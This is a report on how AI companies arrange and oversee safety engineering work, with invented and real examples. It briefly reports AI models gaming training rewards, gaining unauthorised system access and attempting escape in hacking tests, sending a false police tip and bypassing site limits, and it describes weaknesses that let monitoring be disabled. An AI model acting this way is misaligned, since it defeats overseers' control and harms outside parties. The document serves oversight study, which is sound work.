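# How AI companies organise and measure safety engineering teams

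## Safety engineering work and the three choices in arranging it

Safety engineering at an AI company is the technical work of preventing, detecting and responding to harmful behaviour by its models or misuse of them. Safety engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, build the filters around it and investigate when something goes wrong. Policy staff decide what users may do with the model, and lawyers handle the company's legal duties, though engineers and policy staff often share a team.

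A developer with several products has to decide how to divide its safety engineers among them, who manages those engineers, and who may hold back a launch when they find a problem. It also has to judge how good their work is, which is hard because success often means that nothing went wrong. Much of the public information about these decisions comes from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) describing themselves in blog posts, policies and job advertisements. Journalists and at least one member of the US Congress have added to it.

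### The work over one model's life

Safety training starts well before release. Once a model has learned from a very large body of text, developers train it further, rewarding some answers and discouraging others. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a post by staff of Anthropic's Safeguards team, describes their discussions with the training teams about how Claude should behave. Safeguards staff may spot harmful answers later, but they need the training teams to change the model. Together they can adjust the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) or the standing instructions given to the released model.

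Much of training now consists of practice tasks in artificial settings, called environments, with a reward for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rolled back three days of training on a model named Mythos Preview in February 2026, after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. By spring its staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, and in April the company froze all changes for roughly a month. Quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the system while the owners of the environments tested and repaired their own work, so part of the safety work fell to people who ordinarily built training tasks. The checks flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and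 flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it follows the company's usage policy on subjects such as self-harm, whether it treats different groups of people consistently, and whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one example from the same post, testers found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and spread spam. Before launching the tool, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts. The product team's launch therefore depended first on the testers and then on the engineers who acted on their findings.

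Those engineers build safeguards, which are protections around a model such as filters, monitors and account controls. Many safeguards rely on a classifier, a model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or acceptable. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. When one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless requests. Both the computing use and any interference affect every product team that offers a model to customers.

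Once the model is in use, companies monitor it for abuse that the filters missed. Some abuse is visible only in bulk, such as ten thousand political posts from linked accounts that would each look innocent alone. To detect it, Anthropic's engineers have a model summarise individual interactions, and they then analyse the summaries for patterns across an account. Human investigators follow up the worst cases, and a threat intelligence report by Anthropic (2026) describes some that they found between December 2025 and August 2026. Companies can also monitor the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, which the company says takes significant compute.

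Incident response deals with the failures that prevention does not stop. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside organisation's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, and searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for similar behaviour. It also asked outside testers to adopt new rules. In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release auditing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and described new tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Responders and testers depend on each other,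 because testers learn from responders what they overlooked and then build tests for it.

Safety teams also assess catastrophic risk, meaning whether a model could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. At that level, with the right tools and access, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly inside the company and required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use. The people who use the assessors' results therefore include the security team, the company's own researchers and the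 executives who decide on release. Someone also has to collect the results of all this safety work. In OpenAI's job advertisement *Program Manager, Safety*, that person gathers the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff for a safety review of new models and products.

### One model, several products

A product line is a separately managed offering built on a company's models. One model can reach customers by many routes. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* shows that business customers use Claude through a coding agent, an enterprise app, a developer platform, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company does safety training once and it carries over to every route, but the company often has to rebuild, or at least adapt, safeguards and monitoring for each one.

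One reason is that the users differ. A chat app serves the person typing, while an API, the interface through which other firms build a model into their own software, serves a developer whose customers the AI company may have no contact with. A question about toxic doses may mean something different in a hospital's app than in an anonymous chatbot. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, API Safety*, engineers on that team build ways for developers to share how they use a model, so that safeguards can fit the risks of each application.

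Access to data differs even more. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, eligible API customers can keep their content out of the logs used to look for abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems judge each interaction on its own for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI discards after processing. Staff cannot view even flagged content, except for images of suspected child sexual abuse. This makes it hard to catch someone who splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests.

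Anthropic first required 30 days of data retention from business customers who wanted its newest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this policy with OpenAI's approach. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. Anthropic then announced that its automated systems would still search for misuse, but customers could keep the logs in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the flags. OpenAI previewed a comparable design, under which it would learn only the category and severity of an alert. These arrangements change a monitoring team's job, because its engineers cannot check whether a flag was right without opening the flagged conversation.

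The products also differ in their technical constraints. A coding agent runs commands, so the harm may come from an action, such as deleting a database, rather than from what the model writes to the user. In a job advertisement for a researcher on agent safety, OpenAI lists controls such as a second agent that reviews actions, isolation of running programs and limits on permissions. The researcher would build them with the engineers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Speed matters more on the API. A check that adds a second to each reply is a small annoyance in a chat window, but it adds more than three minutes when software calls a model two hundred times in a row.

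A safeguard that works on one route to a model can also be missing from another without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a press account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, gives an example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later used a model to check the human side of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had not treated the contractor platform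 as a place where risk could arise in its previous risk report.

### Three separate choices

Larkfield is an invented company that illustrates the organisational choices. It sells one model through three product lines: a chat app, an API (which another firm also resells on its cloud) and a coding agent. It employs 30 safety engineers. Seven work on safety training, six on testing, nine on safeguards, five on monitoring and incident response, and three on catastrophic risk. All 30 work in one central group under a head of safety. The chief executive decides on launches.

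The seven trainers and three risk assessors serve every product at once, because there is only one model to train and assess. The 14 engineers on safeguards, monitoring and response serve three products with different needs. The six testers have to examine both the model and the products. An equal split of ten engineers per product line would therefore make little sense.

Larkfield has three choices to make, which people often treat as one when they call a safety team "independent" or "integrated". The first is where engineers work, meaning whose meetings they attend and whose code they change. The second is the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's priorities, budget, pay and promotions. The third is release authority, the formal power to delay, restrict or stop a launch.

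Suppose Larkfield moves four safeguard engineers into the coding agent's team. They become embedded engineers, who work day to day inside a product team. They hear about a new feature while it is still being planned, and they can build permission limits into the agent itself. The head of safety still writes their performance reviews and the chief executive still decides on launches, so only the team they work in has changed. In 2026 Anthropic moved engineers in the opposite direction, redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It described the criteria that teams had to meet before returning to their old work, but did not say whether anyone's manager changed.

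Now suppose the four stay where they are, with the same tasks, but Larkfield makes the director of the coding agent their manager. The director has a launch date to meet and, in a difficult quarter, can move two of them onto a feature that customers have asked for. The head of safety can object but has no say over their time. Only the reporting line has changed, and the chief executive has the same power over launches as before.

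Finally, the chief executive could give the head of safety a formal right to hold back any launch, without changing where anyone sits or whom they report to. The engineers' daily work would barely change, but at the meeting the week before release, the head of safety could hold back the product over a test result that would previously have been only advice. The chief executive could later withdraw the right with as little visible change.

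Real companies can separate safety work from release authority in the same way. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules on catastrophic risk, internal experts carry out the assessments and draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans may go ahead. Those with release authority can also limit a release instead of approving or blocking all of it. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first.

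### What outsiders can learn

Formal rules are the easiest part to find because some companies publish them, but what they publish has gaps. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its roadmap of safety goals, while employees see the full version. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the goals require people in different departments to coordinate "across reporting lines", but it doesn't set out what those lines are.

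Job advertisements show what teams are called and what they build. OpenAI lists its API Safety job under the department that runs the API product, which suggests that the engineers work inside a product organisation. Another OpenAI advertisement describes a Safety Engineering team that builds platforms and tools for measuring risk and enforcing safeguards, which sounds more like a central service. Both advertisements describe jobs the company wanted to fill, and neither shows how many people do the work or what happens when a safety engineer and a product manager disagree.

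Reporting lines mostly become public through leaks. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* repeated a Wired report, based partly on an internal memo, about who would oversee OpenAI's safety teams. Official questions can reveal other facts. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, used the company's own reply to point out that the earliest of the hacking-test incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had begun reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

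Outsiders rarely learn the budgets, how many engineers work on each task, what their bonuses are based on, or how often safety staff asked for a delay and were refused. Sometimes they cannot even establish whether a team exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's flat denial. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams now led the work on separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI named the executive in charge of them only when it responded to the story.

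## Shared platform teams

A shared platform team is a central team that builds safety tools and services once for all product lines. Larkfield's 30 safety engineers all work in one central group, which could inspect each product team's plans, study how models fail, or build tools for the chat app, the API and the coding agent to use. Building the tools would make it a shared platform team. The coding agent's developers would then send their traffic through a central malware filter, maintained by the platform team, instead of writing their own.

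The idea of a shared platform team comes from ordinary software companies. Team Topologies' *Key Concepts*, a guide to dividing up software organisations, distinguishes teams that build products for customers from platform teams that supply them with internal services. It recommends that product teams be able to use these services with very little contact with the platform team, and that the platform offer no more than they need. *Key Concepts* also says that nothing harms productivity faster than one team waiting for another, and every product team may have to wait for a central team. DORA's *Platform engineering*, from a Google Cloud research group that surveys software organisations, reports that 90% of organisations had an internal developer platform by 2025 and 76% had a dedicated platform team. Those figures are for software platforms in general, not safety teams.

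A central review board, by contrast, examines each planned launch and returns a decision or a list of objections, so its workload grows with the number of launches. A platform team's filter keeps running on every request after the launch. A company can have both, and the board may use the platform's data in its decisions.

Research groups are harder to tell apart from platform teams because, although they mainly produce methods and findings, some of their work goes straight into the product. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the page of one of its research teams, lists training methods and tests of model behaviour alongside work on the persona that Claude presents to users. The practical difference is that a platform team has to fix a classifier whenever it stops working, even at night, and a research group usually doesn't.

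### Origins in reliability engineering

Google faced a similar problem in keeping its services running. It never had enough site reliability engineers, the software engineers who look after running systems, to cover every service. New Relic's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2021), a software vendor's handbook, credits the field's name to Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who joined Google in 2003 to build a team for this work.

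Google's site reliability engineering (SRE) teams at first took on services one by one. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, describes how a few engineers would study a service, check it against a list, agree on repairs with its developers and train the team that would take it over. This usually took two or three engineers two or three quarters, or four to nine engineer-quarters per service if they worked on it full time. Other services meanwhile waited in a queue. Developers also kept rebuilding the same features, such as logging, in slightly different ways, so a repair to one service was hard to copy to the next.

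Google then built shared frameworks of ready-made code for logging, monitoring and handling overload. A service built on them usually needed one reliability engineer for one quarter. The reliability engineers maintained the platform, while the developers remained on call for bugs in their own applications. Services too minor to get a reliability engineer could still use the tools. Google also kept the older reviews alongside the platform. It reports these figures about itself and offers no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* has since appeared in a completely rewritten edition, so the chapter is better evidence of where the model came from than of what Google does today.

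A later chapter, Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, explains when one specialist team can serve many services. This arrangement works best when the services belong to a single product, use similar technology and come from the same developers or a few related teams. An AI company meets these conditions only in part. Its products share a model, but a chat app and a coding agent have different developers and fail in different ways. Safety failures can also be harder to detect than reliability failures, because users notice an outage within minutes, while nobody may notice a harmful request that a filter missed.

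### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

Anthropic's Safeguards organisation works much like a platform team, although it also includes policy and enforcement staff. The company's own posts and job advertisements are the main evidence for how it works.

Safeguards staff first write the rules for using Claude, considering five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy. Outside experts then try difficult prompts to find weaknesses in the rules. In one such exercise before the 2024 US election, they looked for cases in which Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic says the team responded by adding a banner to the chat app that pointed users to a better source. Anthropic can only show a banner where it controls the screen, so this one could not have protected people who used Claude through another firm's software.

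Advice on training affects every product, because they all use the resulting model. Safeguards staff worked with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm. They passed what they learned to the training team, so that the model would answer with some care instead of simply refusing.

Anthropic's Safeguards team tests each model before release. Other Claude models grade many of the answers, and people check the grading. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic works with government bodies and private firms to test how much the model could help an attacker. Testers check for political bias by sending prompts with opposing viewpoints and comparing the replies.

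Once the model is in use, several classifiers can run on a conversation at the same time, each built to detect one type of harm. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, though in its 2025 description it mentions this check only for its own products. Enforcement staff take action against accounts, ranging from warnings to termination, and try to stop people from opening fraudulent ones.

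Threat intelligence staff look for abuse that the classifiers miss. They compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check it against outside data and watch the forums where attackers talk. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives each group of abusers a code name and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the group's attacks.

Safety work depends on data and infrastructure. Data scientists use a tool that groups conversations by topic, which lets them study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Infrastructure engineers build the systems that run the classifiers and deliver their results to the people who need them.

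In 2025 Anthropic added a research team to work closely with Safeguards. Its ten initial members were to study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's protections), automated red-teaming (using software to attack the company's own defences) and ways of monitoring users and models. The researchers expected quick feedback on whether their methods worked in practice and early warning of new problems. A research group further from the products would get both more slowly.

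Automated red-teaming suits a central team because it is hard to build and tests defences that several products share. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed a system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it does not name the team that built the system.

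### From one classifier to every product

Anthropic's job advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* describes a manager who takes charge of getting finished classifiers into each product during launches. The manager plans how classifiers will reach each platform, since the platforms differ in infrastructure, computing capacity and timetables. On launch day, the manager coordinates the teams from a "war room", with monitoring thresholds and a rollback procedure already written down. Once things settle, other engineers take over the routine work and the manager moves on to the next launch.

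The advertisement lists the trade-offs the manager has to make, and an invented example shows how they interact. Suppose Larkfield's API receives 10 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them (its false positive rate), or 10,000 requests. If the engineers make the classifier stricter to catch more attacks and the rate rises to 0.3%, it will block 30,000. A larger classifier might catch the extra attacks with fewer mistakes, but it would need more computing power, which Larkfield could otherwise use to serve customers. It would probably also be slower, and if replies have to wait for the check, every customer would wait longer.

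These mistakes won't affect all customers equally. A company that sells software to biologists could suffer a large share of them, even if the average error rate looks acceptable. Anthropic's launch manager therefore tracks how often the classifiers flag different groups of customers and helps researchers decide what to retrain first. The manager also handles exemptions for business customers, so even a shared classifier may not treat all traffic alike. The advertisement gives no conditions for granting these exemptions. The role includes driving "go/no-go calls" on deployment, but it is unclear whether the manager could stop a launch against a product director's wishes.

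Sometimes the classifier has to run on another company's computers. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Cloud Inference Safeguards* advertises a job between the Safeguards organisation and the team that serves Claude through outside clouds. The engineer adapts Safeguards' classifiers and policies to work inside the partner's systems. Contracts or regional rules may require some data to stay where it is, which limits what Anthropic can collect. The duties include working to "close the visibility gap" between these clouds and Anthropic's own service, so the company evidently sees less of what happens on the clouds. Anthropic also wants someone senior enough to trade speed against safety without asking a superior. Although Safeguards develops the classifier once, an engineer still makes important decisions about it for each route to customers.

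### The cost of building once

Sharing a safety tool can save a lot of work. Suppose a tool takes 10 engineer-months to build and 2 more to connect to each product. For *n* products, one shared tool takes 10 + 2*n* engineer-months. If each product team builds its own tool directly into its product, the total is 10*n*.

| Products | One shared tool (engineer-months) | Separate tools (engineer-months) |
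|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 30 |
| 8 | 26 | 80 |

A shared tool wastes a little effort at a company with a single product, because the engineers build a general connection that nobody else uses. Larkfield, with three products, saves 14 engineer-months. A company with eight products saves 54, which is more than four engineers' work for a year.

The calculation assumes that the products need the same tool. A filter for dangerous chemistry questions may work nearly as well in a chat app as in an API, but limits on which files an agent may delete are useless in a chat app that cannot delete files. Many tools can be shared but need extra work to fit each product. With three products, sharing takes less total work only if this extra work is under about 4.7 engineer-months per product. With eight, the limit is 6.75.

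Maintenance usually strengthens the case for sharing a classifier, because attackers keep changing their methods and engineers can update one classifier more easily than a separate one for each product. However, a bad update to a shared filter can block customers of every product that uses it at once.

Evidence from ordinary software is mixed too. According to TechTarget, DORA's 2024 survey found that people who used an internal platform had 8% higher individual productivity and 10% higher team performance. But throughput, a measure of how fast organisations deliver changes, was 8% lower, and the stability of those changes was 14% lower. These are survey associations, so the platforms may not have caused all of the difference. DORA (2024) warned that the drawbacks may be greatest when a company requires teams to use the platform for an application's entire life. Some of a safety platform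 will almost certainly have to be mandatory, because a product team in a hurry might skip an optional filter.

### Waiting for the central team

The main objection to a platform team is that it becomes a bottleneck. Product teams send it more requests than it can handle promptly, and either their launches are delayed or they bypass the platform team.

A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly the delays grow. It assumes that requests arrive at random, that the team handles them one at a time in order, and that job lengths vary at random, with many short jobs and a few long ones. If *u* is the share of time that the team is busy, the average wait before it starts on a request is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average job length. If an average job takes a week, product teams wait an average of four weeks when the platform team is busy 80% of the time (0.8/0.2) and 19 weeks when it is busy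 95% of the time (0.95/0.05), although the busier team does only about 19% more work.

Waits grow this fast because requests bunch together. A team with almost no free time often can't clear one bunch before the next arrives, so it falls further behind. If every job took the same time, average waits would halve but still rise steeply as the team neared full capacity. Requests at an AI company may bunch even more than in the queueing model, because several product teams often want to launch with the same new AI model.

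Sharing engineers also shortens waits in a way the single-server model leaves out. Suppose three engineers each serve one product and are each busy 80% of the time. Requests wait, on average, 4 times as long as a job takes. If the engineers share one queue, that falls to about 1.1 times, because nobody sits idle while a colleague's requests pile up. The gain disappears if only one of the three understands the coding agent.

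One reply to the objection is self-service, in which the platform team writes tools and instructions that let product engineers connect a classifier themselves, so many requests never enter the queue. If this removed a quarter of the work from a team that was 95% busy, its average wait would fall from 19 job-lengths to about 2.5. The improvement might be smaller, because the remaining requests would probably be the difficult ones. DORA describes the alternative as a trap in which the platform team spends its time answering tickets and never builds the tools that would reduce them. It also recommends clear feedback when something fails, which matters a lot for safeguards because an engineer may think a filter is running when it isn't. However, self-service shouldn't let anyone switch off a safeguard unnoticed, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platform.

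Priority rules can protect urgent work, but only by delaying other work. Suppose one request in five is urgent, and the team always takes urgent requests next. If the team is busy 95% of the time, urgent requests would wait about 1.2 job-lengths on average, and the others about 23.5. The average over all requests would still be 19. Somebody therefore has to decide whose work can wait, and product directors will rarely volunteer theirs.

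The remaining response is to keep spare capacity. To get from 95% busy down to 80%, a team needs about 19% more capacity for the same work. The engineers' spare time looks wasted in an ordinary week, so a manager under pressure to cut costs may remove the extra capacity. New people also need training before they help much. Anthropic has added capacity by moving existing staff, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 further employees are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This would be harder for Larkfield, which has far fewer people to move.

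### How uniform the coverage is

A platform team should also be able to give every product the same protection. Anthropic's account of what its monitoring missed before summer 2026 shows how this can fail.

By then Anthropic controlled its own use of Claude by reviewing the work of internal coding agents after the fact, restricting the most autonomous agents and automatically checking changes to its infrastructure code. But it acknowledged in August that these controls had not covered evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time. For most other tests, it had only run automated reviews afterwards on a sample of the transcripts.

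Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes part of the problem, the open internet connection, to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. To measure what the models could do without safeguards, Anthropic had left off the ones it normally uses in the customers' version of Claude, and no team had made sure that something else took their place. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

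Anthropic then had trouble finding all the relevant tests. Its July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material in August for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude reviewed more closely. The wider search found no other cases as serious. A company that has to search this widely after an incident probably had no complete list of where its models were running.

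Monitoring of internal agents was also incomplete. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, notes that about half of the text agents processed reached one of the main monitors at some point. After automated filtering, researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. Simple methods could disable the monitoring, and a METR staff member who attacked the system for three weeks found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

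The evaluations, the internal agents and the contractor platform are not product lines. The launch manager's checklist is made for planned launches, but a new test or internal tool may never have a launch date, so nobody is prompted to check whether the safeguards are on. Larkfield could truthfully report that its classifier covered 100% of its three products even if the classifier didn't cover a tool that staff used every day. To prevent this, someone on the platform team would need to keep a list of every place where the model runs, including those without customers.

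Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It is also building controls into the system staff use to run models, so that nobody accidentally starts an agent with weaker protections. This is stronger than relying on each team to connect a monitor, because requests have to go through that system. The controls don't cover outside evaluators' own systems, so Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation and to run their own live monitoring, and depends on them to do so.

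In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considered much less serious. In one, Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that new protections run on "most" evaluations and internal agent use. In Anthropic's tests, these protections blocked every reported case, though the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour.

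## Engineers embedded in product and model teams

A central safety team can only protect the systems it knows about, and it often hears about new features or training tasks after other teams have built them. A company can instead embed safety engineers in those teams.

### Forms of embedding

In the simplest form of embedding, safety engineers join a product team permanently. The four safeguard engineers in Larkfield's coding team, for instance, would stay after a launch to repair the permission limits they had built. This arrangement suits safeguards that only one product needs. OpenAI's API Safety team appears to work this way.

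Other safety engineers join the teams that train the model. They might look for loopholes in practice tasks, choose the example answers that the model learns from, or test whether a change meant to improve the model's coding has made it less cautious. The changes they work on help or harm all of Larkfield's products. OpenAI went further and merged its safety and research groups in July 2026.

A champion is a product engineer who spends part of the week on safety and keeps in touch with a central hub of specialists. Champions are cheap, but they have little time. If Larkfield appointed 12 and gave each half a day a week, it would gain the equivalent of 1.2 full-time engineers. A weekly one-hour call with the hub would take a quarter of each champion's safety time. A champion can notice that a new feature looks risky and knows whom to call, but the remaining three hours a week are not enough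 to build and maintain a classifier.

Microsoft also has a central hub with a large network of contacts throughout the company. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a "Responsible AI Governance Community" supports product groups, business functions and customers, while the company sets one central standard and runs central reviews before release. Besides champions, the network includes a council of executives that holds quarterly oversight meetings. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the central reviewers assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. They also supported more than 450 reviews of what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. Community members who build custom systems for customers brought about 30% of those cases to the central reviewers. Microsoft gives no figure for risky cases that nobody brought forward.

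The last form is a temporary transfer, in which engineers move for a fixed period or until they finish a job. Product engineers may join the safety effort, or safety engineers may join a product team before a difficult launch. Transfers add people much faster than hiring does. When the engineers return to their old teams, they take what they learned with them, but someone else has to maintain what they built.

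### The view that safety is everyone's job

Elon Musk has argued that xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, needs no safety team because every engineer should be responsible for safety. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Musk, recounts his answer to reports that xAI's former safety team had left. Musk replied that safety teams are powerless, that companies keep them to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety".

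This view has some merit, because a separate team can give other engineers an excuse to stop thinking about harm, and a team that nobody has to listen to may exist mostly for show. It also fits how xAI describes itself. The company's job advertisement *Manager, Safety Operations*, which has since closed, describes a flat structure in which all employees are hands-on and leadership goes to those who show initiative.

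Some safety work belongs to no particular product engineer. Someone has to maintain the shared malware classifier, keep the list of places where the model runs and answer alerts at night. If Larkfield gave these jobs to all its engineers equally, each of them could reasonably assume that a colleague was doing them. Interviews with people doing related work at other companies suggest that this happens. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that such work often went undone because nobody knew whose it was. One interviewee described raising a concern and running into the question "Whose job is this?"

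Accounts from former xAI staff are much harsher. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites interviews by The Verge in which one former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last*, which draws on the same reporting, quotes a former employee calling safety a "dead org". Both articles rely on a few anonymous people who spoke to The Verge, so they don't independently confirm each other. Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to make the company faster.

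Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety issues to its leaders. Kim now heads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

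xAI did give an executive some responsibility for safety. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026. If the former staff are right, though, the main problem was that the head of the company wanted fewer restrictions. A separate safety team under the same leader might not have changed much, so xAI is weak evidence about how to arrange engineers. It does show how hard it is to check a claim that everyone is doing a job when no one in particular has to account for it.

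### Early decisions and local deadlines

The usual argument for embedding is that teams make many important safety decisions early. Suppose Larkfield's coding team has to decide in its first week whether the agent will run with all of the user's permissions or in a sealed workspace with a list of folders it may touch. A safety engineer on the team can argue for the sealed workspace while it would take only a few days of work. Six months later, customers will have written scripts that depend on full access, and removing it will break those scripts. A central reviewer who first sees the agent at that point can probably only add a filter or a warning.

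Most research on engineers embedded in product and model teams comes from studies of "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and related concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed empirical studies of people doing this work in companies, published between 2018 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants.

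In the older studies, teams often ignored fairness while designing a feature and reacted only after outsiders reported bias. In several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams looked for bias in their training data while they were still deciding what problem the system should solve. Companies also created more dedicated jobs for this work over the same period. Teams can therefore address fairness earlier, but the studies sampled different people at different companies, and Deng and colleagues cannot tell how much of the change came from where the specialists worked.

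An engineer who joins a team early also takes on its deadlines. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies had to fit their work into timetables and budgets set by model developers or feature teams. This left them too little time, and some could run only superficial checks for bias. When their work threatened to delay a launch or cost money, senior managers often resisted it.

Suppose the engineer in Larkfield's coding team needs ten days to test a new feature that can delete files, and the launch is four days away. A tester in the central group would face the same deadline, but the embedded engineer has spent months helping the team to meet it and will have to work with them afterwards. Having the head of safety decide the engineer's pay and promotion removes one source of pressure, but it does little about the awkwardness of delaying the team.

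### Local knowledge and isolation

Embedded engineers also learn how a product normally behaves. A coding agent may delete thousands of temporary files a day, and someone who knows the build system can tell these deletions from one that deletes a customer's work. A central engineer could learn this too, but would have to do so for every product.

In more than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers reported that tools and guidelines were too general for practitioners' work. A fairness toolkit designed for systems that sort people into categories is of little use for judging whether a chatbot's tone is manipulative. Only 19 of the papers proposed tools made for a particular application, industry or stage of development. In one study, data scientists and product managers had rewritten a general fairness checklist to fit their workflow, and an embedded engineer can do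 this kind of adaptation.

A safety engineer who works alone among product engineers has nobody nearby who can check the safety work. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, and 14 of them worked on their projects as individuals. Mistakes in this work are easy to make. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones applied, then used the results to defend their models. A colleague trained in fairness measurement would probably have stopped them.

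Isolation can also hurt careers. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that product-specific problems may offer a researcher little to publish, sometimes because the data are private. Google DeepMind has likewise rarely published its practical safety work, since most of it involves applying known techniques. A researcher may do valuable work in a product team for two years without producing a paper.

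Companies can reduce this isolation without moving anyone back. In some studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners learned from mentors and from groups of people doing the same job elsewhere in the company. At Larkfield, the four engineers in the coding team could spend one day a week with the central group and have a specialist there review their most important changes. The coding team's director would notice the loss of a fifth of the engineers' time.

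### Influence and uneven results

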